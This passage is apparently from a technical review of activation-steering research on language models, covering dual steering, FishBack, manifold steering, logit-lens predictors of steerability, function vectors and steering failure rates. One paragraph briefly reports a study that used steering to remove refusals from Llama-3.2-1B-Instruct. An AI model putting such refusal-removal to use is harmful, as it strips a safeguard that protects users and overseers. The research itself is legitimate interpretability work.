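Plain addition preserves the off-target distribution when the total probability of the paired words stays roughly constant. This happens, for example, when almost all the probability starts on paired words and each of them, male or female, has a higher slope than every unpaired word, so the unpaired words don't gain probability at intermediate steering strengths. Park and colleagues found that the difference of means between final states often came close to this. The difference between average unembedding vectors, which they also tried as a probe, did so less often. Even in the good cases, plain addition could noticeably change the ranking of the off-target items.

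### Carrying the geometry back to earlier layers

Dual steering works on the final state. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, adapt it to middle layers. If J is again the Jacobian of the later layers, a small change δ changes the final state by about Jδ, and the resulting divergence is approximately

½ δᵀGδ, with G = Jᵀ·Cov·J

Carrying the probe's weights β back in the same way gives q = Jᵀβ. The best small step is proportional to G⁻¹q, again with a constant added to G's diagonal to make it invertible. At the last layer, J is the identity matrix, so the step is the same as in dual steering.

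*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) tested the formula for the divergence on 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. For small changes, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. The formula is therefore reliable close to the starting state, but larger changes require many steps.

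Wang and colleagues found that G is far from uniform. At layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, the effective number of directions that influence the next token is about 18 out of 768, and at layer 11 it is about 131. A change of a given length can therefore have a large effect on the output or almost none, depending on its direction.

They compared FishBack with five existing methods on GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. They steered the concept to the same probability with every method, then divided each existing method's off-target divergence by FishBack's, so ratios above 1 favour FishBack. The median ratios ranged from 1.4 to 6.5 on GPT-2 Small and from 1.8 to 3.6 on the larger models. The table shows some of them.

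| Compared with FishBack | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means over many prompts | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Difference between a single pair of prompts | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| Steps along q, ignoring G | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best of the five methods in each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The third row, which compares FishBack with steps along q, is the fairest test of the geometry. FishBack computes a new direction for every prompt and updates it 30 times, while a difference of means uses the same vector for all prompts. Steps along q also adapt to the prompt, so comparing FishBack with them isolates the contribution of G. That contribution is real but smaller than the largest reported figures.

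The geometry also has to match the layer being steered. When Wang and colleagues used Cov at a middle layer without carrying it back through J, steering reached only 13–37% of the targets on the two larger models. On GPT-2 Small, it mostly did worse than steering that ignored the geometry.

These results call for caution, partly because all three concepts tested are verb endings: third person, "-ing" and past tense. Only experiments can show how much off-target change the method avoids for concepts such as refusal or joy at useful steering strengths. Wang and colleagues argue that three concepts are enough because their theory proves the advantage for any concept, but the proof covers only the total change in the output from a small step. The figures for the larger models also leave out the deepest layer tested in each, about three quarters of the way through, where only 3 of 36 comparisons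 showed a statistically significant advantage.

The comparison includes only cases where both methods reached the target, which can hide failures. Steering with a single pair of prompts at layer 3 of GPT-2 Small reached 13% of the targets. FishBack reached only 68% to 75% on Qwen3-8B, though this was more than any other method.

A more serious problem is how Wang and colleagues measure off-target change. They remove all the paired words, rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and compare the results before and after steering. In the toy readout, "friend" is the only word left, so it always has 100% after rescaling. The measure would therefore be zero even when "friend" rises from 27% to 58%, which is the off-target change that dual steering is meant to prevent. The paired words also began with at least 70% of the probability in their tests, because they selected contexts in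 the same way as Park and colleagues, although they justify the measure by saying that these words have a small share. The reported reductions therefore describe only how probability is divided among the other words, which began with 30% or less.

Computing a direction for each prompt also gives up the main convenience of steering, a single vector that works on every prompt. Picozzi's compromise is to average G over a set of reference prompts and compute one update from the average. These updates worked on prompts that were not used to compute them, and they changed the output on the reference prompts less than plain updates did.

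### Following curves in the hidden states

Manifold steering follows a path based on the hidden states the model normally produces. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the hidden states at layer 28 for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages, which form a rough circle in the order of the week.

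To steer from one day to another, they replaced the hidden state with points along this curve or along the straight line between the same two averages. Along the curve, probability passed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday and so on, while along the straight line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Goodfire's own summary, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, adds that some of the probability on the straight line went to tokens that aren't days.

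They repeated the experiment with months, letters and ages. To score a path, they measured how far its outputs strayed from a second curve, fitted to the model's unsteered output distributions. On average, the outputs of straight paths strayed 2.8 times as far as those of curved ones. They also searched for hidden states that would make the outputs follow this second curve. For weekdays, the resulting path matched the fitted curve of hidden states with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, the match was weaker, at 0.47 compared with 0.24.

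This score measures something different from the measures used by Park and colleagues. Suppose we want to replace Monday with Thursday. By Park and colleagues' standard, probability should move directly from Monday to Thursday, and any rise in Tuesday's probability on the way is off-target change. By the standard of Wurgaft and colleagues, passing through Tuesday is natural and a direct jump is a fault. Which standard is better depends on the purpose. Someone adjusting age probably wants the intermediate values, while someone changing "father" to "mother" wants nothing in between. Only probability that leaks to tokens that aren't days is a side effect by both standards.

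Fitting the curve requires labelled examples and knowing whether the values form a circle or a line. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) removes both requirements by training a small network to reproduce the distances between output distributions, though someone must still list the relevant tokens. The resulting paths reached the target on all four tasks. They stayed closer to natural outputs than the fitted curve did for weekdays and months, but not for letters and ages.

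A curved path helps only if the hidden states lie on a surface that is curved enough. *Curveball Steering* (2026) tested this on artificial data spread over spheres of different sizes. Straight steering failed badly on the small, strongly curved spheres, especially at high strength, while the curved method remained stable. The failure on small spheres is partly due to scale, since a step of a given length leaves a small sphere sooner than a large one.

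### What a better path shows

None of these methods changes the unembedding vectors. If one of them reaches the same target with less off-target change than the straight path, then those vectors already allowed the cleaner output. The weekday experiments show this especially clearly, because both paths end at the same hidden state and differ only in between.

The theorem guarantees the smallest possible off-target change, but that change can still be large. If we add "boss" at (0, −1) to the toy readout and start from (3, 0), "father" has 91% and "friend" and "boss" have 4.5% each. A perfect probe for "mother" again has weights (−2, 0), and both of the theorem's assumptions hold. But dual steering now follows the same straight line as plain addition, and "friend" and "boss" rise to 25% each at the halfway point. No path avoids this side effect, because p(father)·p(mother) = p(friend)·p(boss)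 everywhere in this readout, so whenever "father" and "mother" are equally likely, "friend" and "boss" together have at least half the probability.

At (−3, 0), "mother" has 91% and the other two words are back at 4.5%. This readout therefore allows steering to replace one word with another while leaving the other two words' probabilities unchanged, but not to produce a mixture without changing them. In the real models, some of the off-target change left by dual steering or FishBack may also come from this limit, and some may come from inaccurate probes or the approximations in the algorithms. The published comparisons only compare methods with each other, so they can't separate these causes.

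The experiments by Park, Wang, Wurgaft and their respective colleagues also measure only the next-token distribution. None of them tests whether a long answer generated with this steering stays fluent, stays on topic or expresses the concept throughout. A small off-target change at one position could alter the token chosen there, and every later prediction depends on that token. Wurgaft and colleagues leave longer outputs, and concepts such as refusal and sycophancy, to future work.

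The amount of computation is also an obstacle. On an 8-billion-parameter model, FishBack takes the equivalent of about 340 partial runs of the network to steer one prediction. Steering every token of a 300-token answer would take the equivalent of about 100,000 partial runs.

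## Does reading a vector through the readout predict whether it will steer?

Calculating a new direction for every prompt takes a lot of computation, so most people still add one fixed vector and find out by trial whether it works. A quicker check is to apply the readout to the vector as if it were a hidden state and see which tokens the vector favours.

Whether this check is any good depends on how the vector affects the output. Adding αv at a middle layer changes the last hidden state by αv + R(α), where R(α) is again the change in what the later layers add. Apart from the final rescaling, token i's logit then changes by

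α(w̃_i·v) + w̃_i·R(α)

The term α(w̃_i·v) is the vector's direct contribution to the logit. The term w̃_i·R(α) comes from later computation, and reading v through the readout gives no information about it. If the readout were the main limit on steering, and the later layers did little with the vector, the reading should predict which vectors steer the model successfully.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

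In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's readout to the hidden state after each layer and called this the logit lens. In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, readings from the early layers were nonsense or shallow guesses, while those from the middle layers were often close to the final prediction. After "model with 175", for example, the top guess was "million" in the middle layers and a comma in the last ones. But when a passage repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" appeared in the readings only in the last few layers. Until then, the model must have stored the word in a form the lens could not read.

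The post also points out that a network could rotate its hidden state at every layer and still perform the same computation, which would make every intermediate lens reading meaningless. In the toy readout with "father" at (1, 0), "mother" at (−1, 0) and "friend" at (0, 1), suppose one more layer turns every state from (x₁, x₂) to (−x₂, x₁). Before that layer, the lens reads the state (0, 2) as "friend". The layer turns it into (−2, 0), and the model outputs "mother". A steering vector (0, 1) added before the turn would also read as "friend" but promote "mother". The post suggests that skip connections and the penalty on large weights make such changes of coordinates less likely, but they don't rule them out.

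Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023 to deal with this problem. It applies a learned map, h → Ah + b, to each layer's state before the readout. In the toy example, training could set A to the quarter turn. The tuned lens estimates what the model will eventually predict, whereas the logit lens gives what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

### A score that predicts which concepts steer

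Two studies from April 2026 used the logit lens to predict steering and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tests each concept on a set of prompts that each have one correct next token. The paper's score, A_lin, is the share of those prompts for which the logit lens ranks the correct token first at a given layer. It uses the hidden states of unsteered prompts, not the steering vector.

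The main test used pairs of answers such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "solid" and "liquid", with about 22 items per answer and the same number of templates for each pair. Billa computed the steering vector as the difference of means between prompts with the target answer and prompts with the other answer, then added it to the latter and measured how much the target's probability rose. Across 23 or 24 concepts, the rank correlation between the highest A_lin at any layer and the largest rise was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Within a concept, A_lin also indicated which layers steered best, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.92.

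In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, A_lin was zero up to layer 15 for all five of the broader task families tested, and then rose sharply. A vector from "London" to "Paris" had no effect at layer 13, but at layer 22 it made the model place Big Ben in Paris.

The correlation is high partly because many concepts scored near zero and hardly steered, which doesn't help anyone choose among the rest. Among concepts with a score above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B, but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. Depth also contributes, because both A_lin and the steering effect increase with it. Controlling for depth lowered the pooled correlation across layers from 0.78 to 0.51.

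It is also unclear whether the readout explains why A_lin predicts steering. Billa argues that the readout is roughly linear, so the tokens that v favours should decide the outcome. But the target's score when v alone is read through the readout had correlations of 0.73 to 0.84 with the effect, and so predicted it less well than A_lin did. A_lin measured in Gemma also predicted steering in Qwen 7B and Llama 8B almost as well as A_lin measured in those models. Both results would fit a simpler explanation, that A_lin partly measures how well models can answer the prompts. In Gemma, A_lin ranged from 0.47 to 0.95 on prompts that the model answered correctly and from 0 to 0.17 on the others.

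Reading the vector through the readout does explain one failure that A_lin does not predict. For odd and even numbers, A_lin reached 0.27, yet steering towards "odd" raised its probability by less than one percentage point. In the steering vector's reading, "odd" ranked below 13,000th among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens.

The logit lens predicted the best layer for steering better than the alternatives did. A trained probe distinguished target prompts from the others with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but its accuracy did not predict how well steering would work. When the task was to continue a sequence, such as the months, steering at the probe's best layer raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. The tuned lens identified the best layer for only one of the five task families, while the logit lens identified the best layer, or one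 almost as good, for four. This would make sense if these vectors mainly affect the output directly, because the tuned lens detects an answer that later layers have yet to translate into output coordinates.

Billa also used steering to remove refusals from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Refusal has no single correct token, so Billa replaced A_lin with a measure of how well the steering direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. That measure closely tracked the effect of steering, but it resembles the uninformative probe much more than a reading through the readout, so the refusal result doesn't support the logit lens as a predictor.

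### Vectors that steer but read as nonsense

A function vector is meant to make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, rather than say one particular word. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) built such vectors for 12 tasks in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Each vector is the mean hidden state at the end of a prompt with five worked examples, minus the mean at the end of the same prompt without them, with both means taken over 15 inputs. Nadaf tried strengths from 0.5 to 5 at layers throughout the network and chose the best strengths and layers.

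Nadaf compared steering with the logit lens, which was applied to unsteered prompts without examples. A task counted as readable if, at some layer, the correct token was among the ten highest-ranked for more than 10% of prompts, and as steerable if the steered model answered more than 10% correctly. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 were both readable and steerable, 10 were only steerable, 3 were only readable and 1 was neither. The two measures therefore usually agreed, and in most of the cases where they disagreed, the task was steerable but not readable.

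The best-known case is country capitals in the Llama base model. Adding the vector at layer 4 of 32 gave 88.0% correct answers with the best of eight prompt templates and 66.5% on average across the templates, but the logit lens never had more than 5.6% of the capitals among its top ten tokens. The 5.6% comes from the last layer, where the lens is the model's ordinary output. Without examples or steering, the model gave the capital only 8% of the time, so there were few correct answers for the lens to detect.

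Nadaf also applied the lens after steering and still recovered at most 7.8% of the capitals. According to the ICML abstract of *Steerable but Not Decodable*, vectors in Llama and Gemma steer the output without leaving a trace that the lens can detect. This can be true at middle layers but not at the last one, where the lens reading is the model's output. If steering makes the capital the next token, that reading must rank it first.

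The two scores probably differ because they measure different things. An answer counts as correct if the capital appears anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens score counts only one specific token at one position. The reading may also have used a different steering strength. The largest gap in the study, 96.0% against 4.7%, is for the first letter of a word in the instruction-tuned Llama. There the lens score counted only the bare letter, although Llama normally writes a letter after another word as a token that includes the preceding space. Billa had a similar problem with digits in Mistral, and it disappeared once the code checked the right token.

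Reading the function vectors themselves gives better evidence. Nadaf put each vector through the readout and listed its 50 highest-scoring tokens. On average, only 0.3% to 3.5% of them were correct answers to the task, depending on the model. Even for vectors that produced the correct past tense over 90% of the time, the highest tokens included fragments such as "deo" and "aday".

This fits the geometry, because a function vector, like the persona vectors of Bigelow and colleagues, needs later layers to adapt its effect to the prompt. The correct answer is "Paris" for France but "Rome" for Italy, and the vector's direct push on the logits is the same in every prompt. That push could still help a little by lowering the logits of common competitors such as "the" and "a", but a list of the tokens the vector raises most would not show this.

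### Could a better decoder find the answer?

Nadaf tried two other decoders in case the unsteered states held the answers in a form that the logit lens could not read. A simplified tuned lens left 13 of 14 gaps open (this part of the study counts 14 instead of 10). But this lens could only rescale and shift each coordinate separately, which can't undo even the quarter turn in the toy example, so the states may still hold the answers in different coordinates.

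A small neural network trained on the hidden states was more successful, closing 5 of the 10 gaps. For Gemma's instruction-tuned version, it raised the readability of first letters from 8% to 91%. As a control, Nadaf trained a second network on shuffled answers, so it could learn which answers were common but not which input each one belonged to. A gap counted as closed only if the first network clearly did better than the control.

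The five remaining gaps are weaker evidence than they seem. Three concern the colours of objects, but there are only about eight colours, so a top-ten list can include them all, and the control scored even higher than the real network. The network also scored zero on plurals in the Gemma base model, although the plain logit lens found 80% of them. It had to predict words for inputs it had never seen, and most of those words had probably never been a correct answer during its training, so its failure on a task does not show that the information is missing.

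### Do the two studies conflict?

The two studies mostly measured different things:

| | Billa | Nadaf |
|---|---|---|
| Desired output | The same token for every prompt | A different answer for each input |
| Source of the vector | Prompts with different answers | Prompts with and without examples |
| Strength | The plain difference of means | The best of 0.5 to 5 times the difference |
| Where it works best | Mostly the last quarter of the network | On average, a third to half of the way through |
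| What counts as readable | Correct token ranked first | Correct token in the top ten |
| What counts as success | Higher probability of the target | Correct answer in the generated text |

A direct push suits the cases in the first column because it can raise the logit of one fixed token in every prompt, and few layers remain near the end of the network to alter the push. Function vectors are added earlier and depend on later layers to produce a different answer for each prompt.

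Billa concludes that a difference-of-means vector will have a negligible effect if A_lin stays below 0.05 at every layer, but a result from the Llama base model conflicts with this rule. For the colours of objects, the lens never ranked the correct token in its top ten for more than 2.4% of prompts, so A_lin must have been at most 0.024. Yet a function vector, which is also a difference of means, raised accuracy from 3% to 36%. The rule seems to hold only for vectors that push towards a fixed token.

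In both studies, results also track how well the model can already do the task, though neither study focuses on this. In all six of Nadaf's models, steering worked better on tasks that the model could already do without examples, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.87. A_lin also rises with the model's own accuracy. Much of the apparent link between reading and steering may come from the model's existing ability at the task, which would affect both.

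### Faint readings can matter

A reading that looks like noise doesn't prove that a vector has no useful direct push. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, studied the directions of the final state that the readout amplifies least. The method is singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix of unembedding vectors (with the gains included and the average vector subtracted) as

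W = Σ σ_k a_k v_kᵀ

Each v_k is a direction of the state, a_k is the pattern of logit changes it causes, and σ_k is the strength of the effect. Xu took the 5% of directions with the smallest σ_k and, in 1,024 documents, replaced the state's component along them with its average. This moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but it changed the output distribution several times as much on average in all ten models tested, which ranged from 70 million to 8 billion parameters.

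The two measures disagree because they weight tokens differently. The size of a logit change counts every pair of tokens equally:

‖Δℓ‖² = (1/V) Σ_{i<j} (Δℓ_i − Δℓ_j)²

(This holds once we subtract the average change, which softmax ignores.) The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new outputs is, for small changes, about

½ Σ_{i<j} p_i p_j (Δℓ_i − Δℓ_j)²

Here only pairs of probable tokens matter. If "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of 50%, raising the logit of "cup" by 0.5 and lowering that of "glass" by 0.5 changes their probabilities to 73% and 27%. The same logit changes to two words that each have a probability of one in a million would barely change the output.

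Xu found that the difference between the two leading tokens' vectors lies in the weakest directions several times more than chance would predict. A steering vector along those directions could therefore change whether the model outputs "cup" or "glass", even if the vector's reading across the whole vocabulary looked like noise. Computing (w̃_i − w̃_j)·v for the tokens that compete in the prompts of interest would be more informative than listing the vector's 50 highest tokens.

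However, the weakest directions changed the output more than random ones in only 47% to 68% of documents, depending on the model, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss. Xu also changed only the final state and tested no steering vectors. These results show that a small direct push can be enough to change the output, but they don't show that function vectors work this way.

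### Taking the direct push out

A better way to separate the direct push from later computation is to remove the push, as *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* did with its tool-switching vectors. The prompt listed 15 tools and ended just before the tool's name, so the next few tokens determined the choice. The experimenters added the vector once, at the last position of the prompt.

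They first compared the steering vector with an output direction of the same length, which is the unembedding vector of the target name's first token minus that of the source name's first token. Adding this direction changes almost only the logits of those two tokens. The table gives the share of about 100 tool pairs that each vector switched.

| Model | Layer | Steering vector | Output direction |
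|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 22 | 41% | 20% |
| | 27 | 45% | 70% |
| | 33 (last) | 44% | 71% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 23 | 46% | 0% |
| | 28 | 59% | 36% |
| | 35 (last) | 67% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 26% | 9% |
| | 25 | 44% | 73% |
| | 31 (last) | 53% | 73% |

Near the end of the network, the output direction worked better than the steering vector. In earlier layers, the output direction lost most of its effect, while the steering vector kept much more. Neither worked a quarter of the way through the network.

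They then removed each steering vector's components along the output directions of all 15 tools. At the last layer, the rest of the vector switched at most 2 of 210 pairs. At the middle layer where the steering vector had the largest advantage over the output direction, 92% to 100% of the original switches survived. The middle-layer result also makes it unlikely that the vector worked by lowering the scores of the other tools' names, since the removal left little direct push on any of them.

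Another test gave the tools new names, such as "mail" for "send_email", and reused the old vectors. At the same middle layers, these vectors led the models to write the target's new name in 44 of 210 pairs for Gemma, 13 for Qwen and 27 for Llama, compared with 1 to 4 for random vectors. Vectors rebuilt under the new names succeeded in 60 to 132 pairs, so most of a vector's effect seems tied to the name or the wording of the tool list. But some of the effect must depend on the tool itself, because making the first token of "send_email" more likely could not produce "mail".

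The share of steering that comes from a direct push therefore depends mainly on depth. At the last layer, the whole effect is direct because no later layers remain. For the tool vectors, a pure push already beats the steering vector about three quarters of the way through Gemma and Llama, while around the middle nearly all the effect passes through later computation. Function vectors also enter early enough to depend on later layers, although no one has removed their direct push to measure how much. A poor reading is a good reason to reject a vector meant for the last few layers, provided that the reading compares the tokens that compete, but not to reject one meant for the middle layers.

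A reading for middle layers would have to include the later layers' effect, as (Jᵀw̃_i)·v does for small strengths. With Murphy and Brostow's averaged Jacobian J, this would take only slightly more compute than the logit lens. But an average would again give each token the same push in every prompt, so it could not show how one function vector leads to "Paris" in one prompt and "Rome" in another. Computing J separately for each prompt would capture that difference, but would take about as much compute as trying the vector.

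## How often does steering fail, and do the failures fit the geometry?

In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran 1.42 million steering trials. They steered three small chat models towards 150 concepts, with the same 50 prompts for each concept. For every concept they built two vectors, one from a difference of means and one from a probe, using 50 texts that show the concept and 50 that don't. They tried the difference-of-means vector at 45 strengths and the probe vector at 18.

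A judge model then sorted the answers into three groups: those that lack the concept, those that show the concept and still respond to the prompt (counted as successes), and those that are incoherent or irrelevant. On a sample of 600 answers, human labels agreed well with the judge's (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| Model | Vector | All concepts | Formatting and wording | Tone and structure | Persona and topic |
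|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Difference of means | 18.7 | 10.3 | 24.1 | 23.1 |
| | Probe | 10.7 | 6.9 | 13.2 | 12.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Difference of means | 22.2 | 12.2 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| | Probe | 23.2 | 14.7 | 29.8 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Difference of means | 16.1 | 9.2 | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| | Probe | 18.4 | 10.4 | 24.5 | 21.8 |

The full number of answers is 1,417,500, which is 150 concepts × 50 prompts × 3 models × 63 strengths. The rates in the table therefore appear to be averages over every strength, including those too weak to do anything and those strong enough to wreck the text, so they don't mean that steering fails for four concepts out of five. The table leaves out only the pairs of concept and prompt where the unsteered answer already showed the concept.

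A success rate of 18.7% over 45 strengths means that steering works at about eight strengths for the average pair. It could work at about eight strengths for every pair, or at all 45 for about a fifth of the pairs and at none for the rest. Testing more very large strengths would lower the rate without changing the model.

The share of pairs that succeed at some strength is a better measure of what a vector can reach. Fan and colleagues use it as the upper limit for a search method. The method predicts success from the hidden states at the first few tokens and tries the most promising strengths first. With up to 20 tries, it found a working strength for about 98% of the pairs that had one. It did significantly better than reusing the strength that worked best for the same concept on other prompts, although that method gets only one try.

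### A window of strengths

As steering strength increased, steadily fewer answers lacked the concept and more were incoherent, so the success rate rose and then fell. Some concepts went from no effect to incoherence within a small range of strengths, while others worked over a wide range. Changing the prompt also shifted the range that worked, but less than changing the concept did.

The readout account predicts such a window because the target token's logit must first catch up with the leading token's, and a token whose logit rises faster may later overtake it. When the vector acts on the final state, the prompt affects only the starting logits, whereas the concept also determines the vector and therefore how fast every logit changes, which would explain why the concept matters more.

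But the window is weak evidence for the readout account, because almost any theory predicts that a tiny push does nothing and a huge one ruins the text. A stricter test would compute the slopes and check whether the tokens that fill the broken answers are the ones the slopes predict will overtake the target. Fan and colleagues' success predictor doesn't test this, because it relies mostly on how well the change in the hidden states lines up with the steering vector and doesn't use the unembedding vectors. Adding the slopes to its inputs would show whether the readout explains anything that the hidden states don't.

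### Why is formatting so hard?

Steering succeeds about half as often for formatting and wording concepts as for the others. This is odd given how the readout works. Unlike a persona, an emoji, a bold marker or the phrase "Of course" depends on a few common tokens, and a vector that raises their logits should be easy to find. Fan and colleagues suggest that linear vectors capture surface features less well than abstract ones, but this mostly restates the finding.

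The list of 50 formatting concepts offers a better clue. Fan and colleagues say they kept some that looked impossible to steer. Nine of the 50 fix what the answer must begin or end with, four require an exact number of sentences or bullet points, and at least eight apply to the whole text, such as writing in upper case or without punctuation. All of these require the model to produce the right tokens at the right places, but a constant vector pushes equally hard at every position.

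Suppose an answer should open with "Of course", and "Of" has a probability of 0.1% at the first position and 0.001% at each of the next 200. A vector that multiplies the odds of "Of" by e⁷, or about 1,100, at every position raises the first probability to 52% and each of the others to 1.1%, which makes at least one stray "Of" 89% likely. Exact counts are even harder to achieve. If steering gives each of ten lines the same independent chance of being a bullet point, the answer has exactly three bullet points at most 27% of the time.

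Rules for the whole text are hard to satisfy because every token must obey them. If each token has a 99% chance of obeying the rule, only 13% of 200-token answers obey it throughout. Several of the persona and topic concepts are much easier to satisfy, because an answer that "mentions music" needs to do so only once. With a 1% chance at each of 200 tokens, 87% of answers succeed. Real tokens are not independent, since a model that has started in capitals tends to continue in capitals, but rules for the whole text should still be harder to satisfy.

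If these explanations are right, steering should succeed more often on other formatting concepts that also need only one occurrence, such as including a date or a remark in parentheses, than on concepts with a set position, count or whole-text rule. The existing data could test this. If steering doesn't succeed more often on the single-occurrence concepts, timing isn't the main problem.

Evidence that timing matters comes from Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*. They measured how an instruction in the prompt changes the hidden states while a model writes its answer. For flattery in Llama 3.2 3B, the instruction changed the states strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, and they saw the same pattern for other traits and models. They then trained a steering method that keeps one direction per layer but sets its strength separately for each token:

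h + α·λ(h)·v, with λ(h) = max(0, u·h + c)

Here u and c are learned, so the current state determines how strongly to steer. On three benchmarks, this method beat existing steering methods, especially when the text had to stay coherent. Training also changes the direction v, so the gain doesn't come from timing alone. A cleaner test would hold v fixed and vary only the strength from token to token.

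### Vectors that push the wrong way

In the trials by Fan and colleagues, a failed answer could come from a bad vector, a bad strength or an unlucky choice of token. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, removed much of this uncertainty by scoring only the logits of two possible answers. Braun used 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Each question had one answer that matched the target behaviour and one that didn't. Braun steered Llama 2 7B Chat by adding a difference-of-means vector, computed from 250 training questions, at layer 13.

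The vectors helped on average, but they moved the two logits in the wrong direction for 29% to 43% of the test questions, depending on how Braun wrote the training prompts. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets of questions.

A missing region can't explain these failures, because the answers are tokens such as "Yes", "No", "A" and "B", which the model can easily rank first. A purely direct push could explain them, because it favours the same answer to every question and so fails on half the questions when the matching answers are evenly split. The failure rate on the worst sets of questions is close to 50%, but a vector with random effects would also fail half the time.

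Braun looked for the cause in the training data. Each training question gives a difference Δ between the hidden state with the matching answer and the one with the other answer, and the steering vector s is the average of these differences. Where the differences pointed in similar directions, steering worked better and fewer questions moved the wrong way. The lengths show how far apart the directions were. Since s is the average, the part of Δ that points along s has an average length of ‖s‖. If all the differences are about equally long, this gives

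average cosine between Δ and s ≈ ‖s‖ / (average of ‖Δ‖)

In the most steerable sets, the differences were about twice as long as s, so the average cosine was about 0.5. In the least steerable sets, they were more than four times as long, so the average cosine was below 0.25.

This suggests that the vector represents its own training examples badly. Collecting more examples would probably not help much, because in most sets the vector from 150 examples already had a cosine above 0.95 with the one from 500. Seven ways of writing the training prompts produced quite different vectors, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, yet most of them tended to succeed and fail on the same sets of questions. Braun concludes that some behaviours don't correspond to a single direction, so no constant vector represents them well.

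The data don't establish that conclusion, because seven difference-of-means vectors can share a weakness that a trained vector would not have. Braun also reports that classifiers could separate the matching from the non-matching states with little or no overlap, even in less steerable sets. This result doesn't show whether a good direction exists, because the classifiers were tested on the same 1,000 states they were trained on. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat surface can perfectly separate almost any 1,000 points, however they are labeled.

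*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extended this work to six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and 38 sets of questions. The paper defines steerability as the change in the logit difference per unit of steering strength. The best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups of states, which had a correlation of 0.76 with it. In artificial data with a known true direction, the ratio also had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated vector matched that direction.

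Vector length may explain some of the first correlation. If the vectors keep their original lengths, a longer vector changes the activations more per unit of strength and also has a higher signal-to-noise ratio. But length can't explain all of the correlation, because the average cosine between the differences and the vector doesn't depend on length and predicted steerability nearly as well. Length also can't explain Braun's result that fewer questions move the wrong way when the differences agree more, since changing a vector's length usually changes the size of a small shift but not its direction.

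### Outputs that the model already produces

Comparing steering with prompting is one of the simplest ways to rule out a limit of the readout as the cause of a steering failure. If an instruction or a few examples make the model produce the desired output, some final state gives that output, so steering must have failed for another reason.

Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, made such a comparison on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks included finding a word's antonym, a country's capital and a translation. One method adds a function vector to the hidden state, here the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads. Another replaces the hidden state with a task vector, which is a hidden state taken from a prompt with worked examples. The table shows how many combinations of model and task had a steered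 accuracy above a given share of the same model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt.

| Method | Over 50% | Over 75% | Over 90% | Over 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Every row uses the best layer for each combination. The best settings also come from a search over eight strengths and eight numbers of attention heads, so the improvement from the first row to the second reflects both a better strength and a better vector. In a quarter of the combinations, steering still reached less than half the accuracy that the model achieved with examples in the prompt. The readout can produce the answers that steering missed, because the same model gives them when it sees examples.

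*Steering off Course* also covers DoLa, a method for making models more factual. DoLa divides the final token probabilities by those the logit lens gives for an earlier layer. If x is the final state and x′ the earlier one, the new logits are w_i·(x − x′), since any biases cancel. Apart from a cut-off for unlikely tokens, DoLa therefore steers the final state by −x′, which differs at each position. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it raised accuracy from 26% to 32% for the first Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% for Pythia 6.9B, but it helped none of the other eight models on this measure. Da Silva and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers start to rise at the same late layer. An earlier state then contains little information about which answer is right, so subtracting it can't help much.

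For open-ended text, the usual comparison is a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. A judge model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

*AxBench* scores an answer zero if any of its ratings is zero, so even an answer full of the concept scores zero if it ignores the question. In the original results on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, prompting beat every steering method, and fine-tuning came second.

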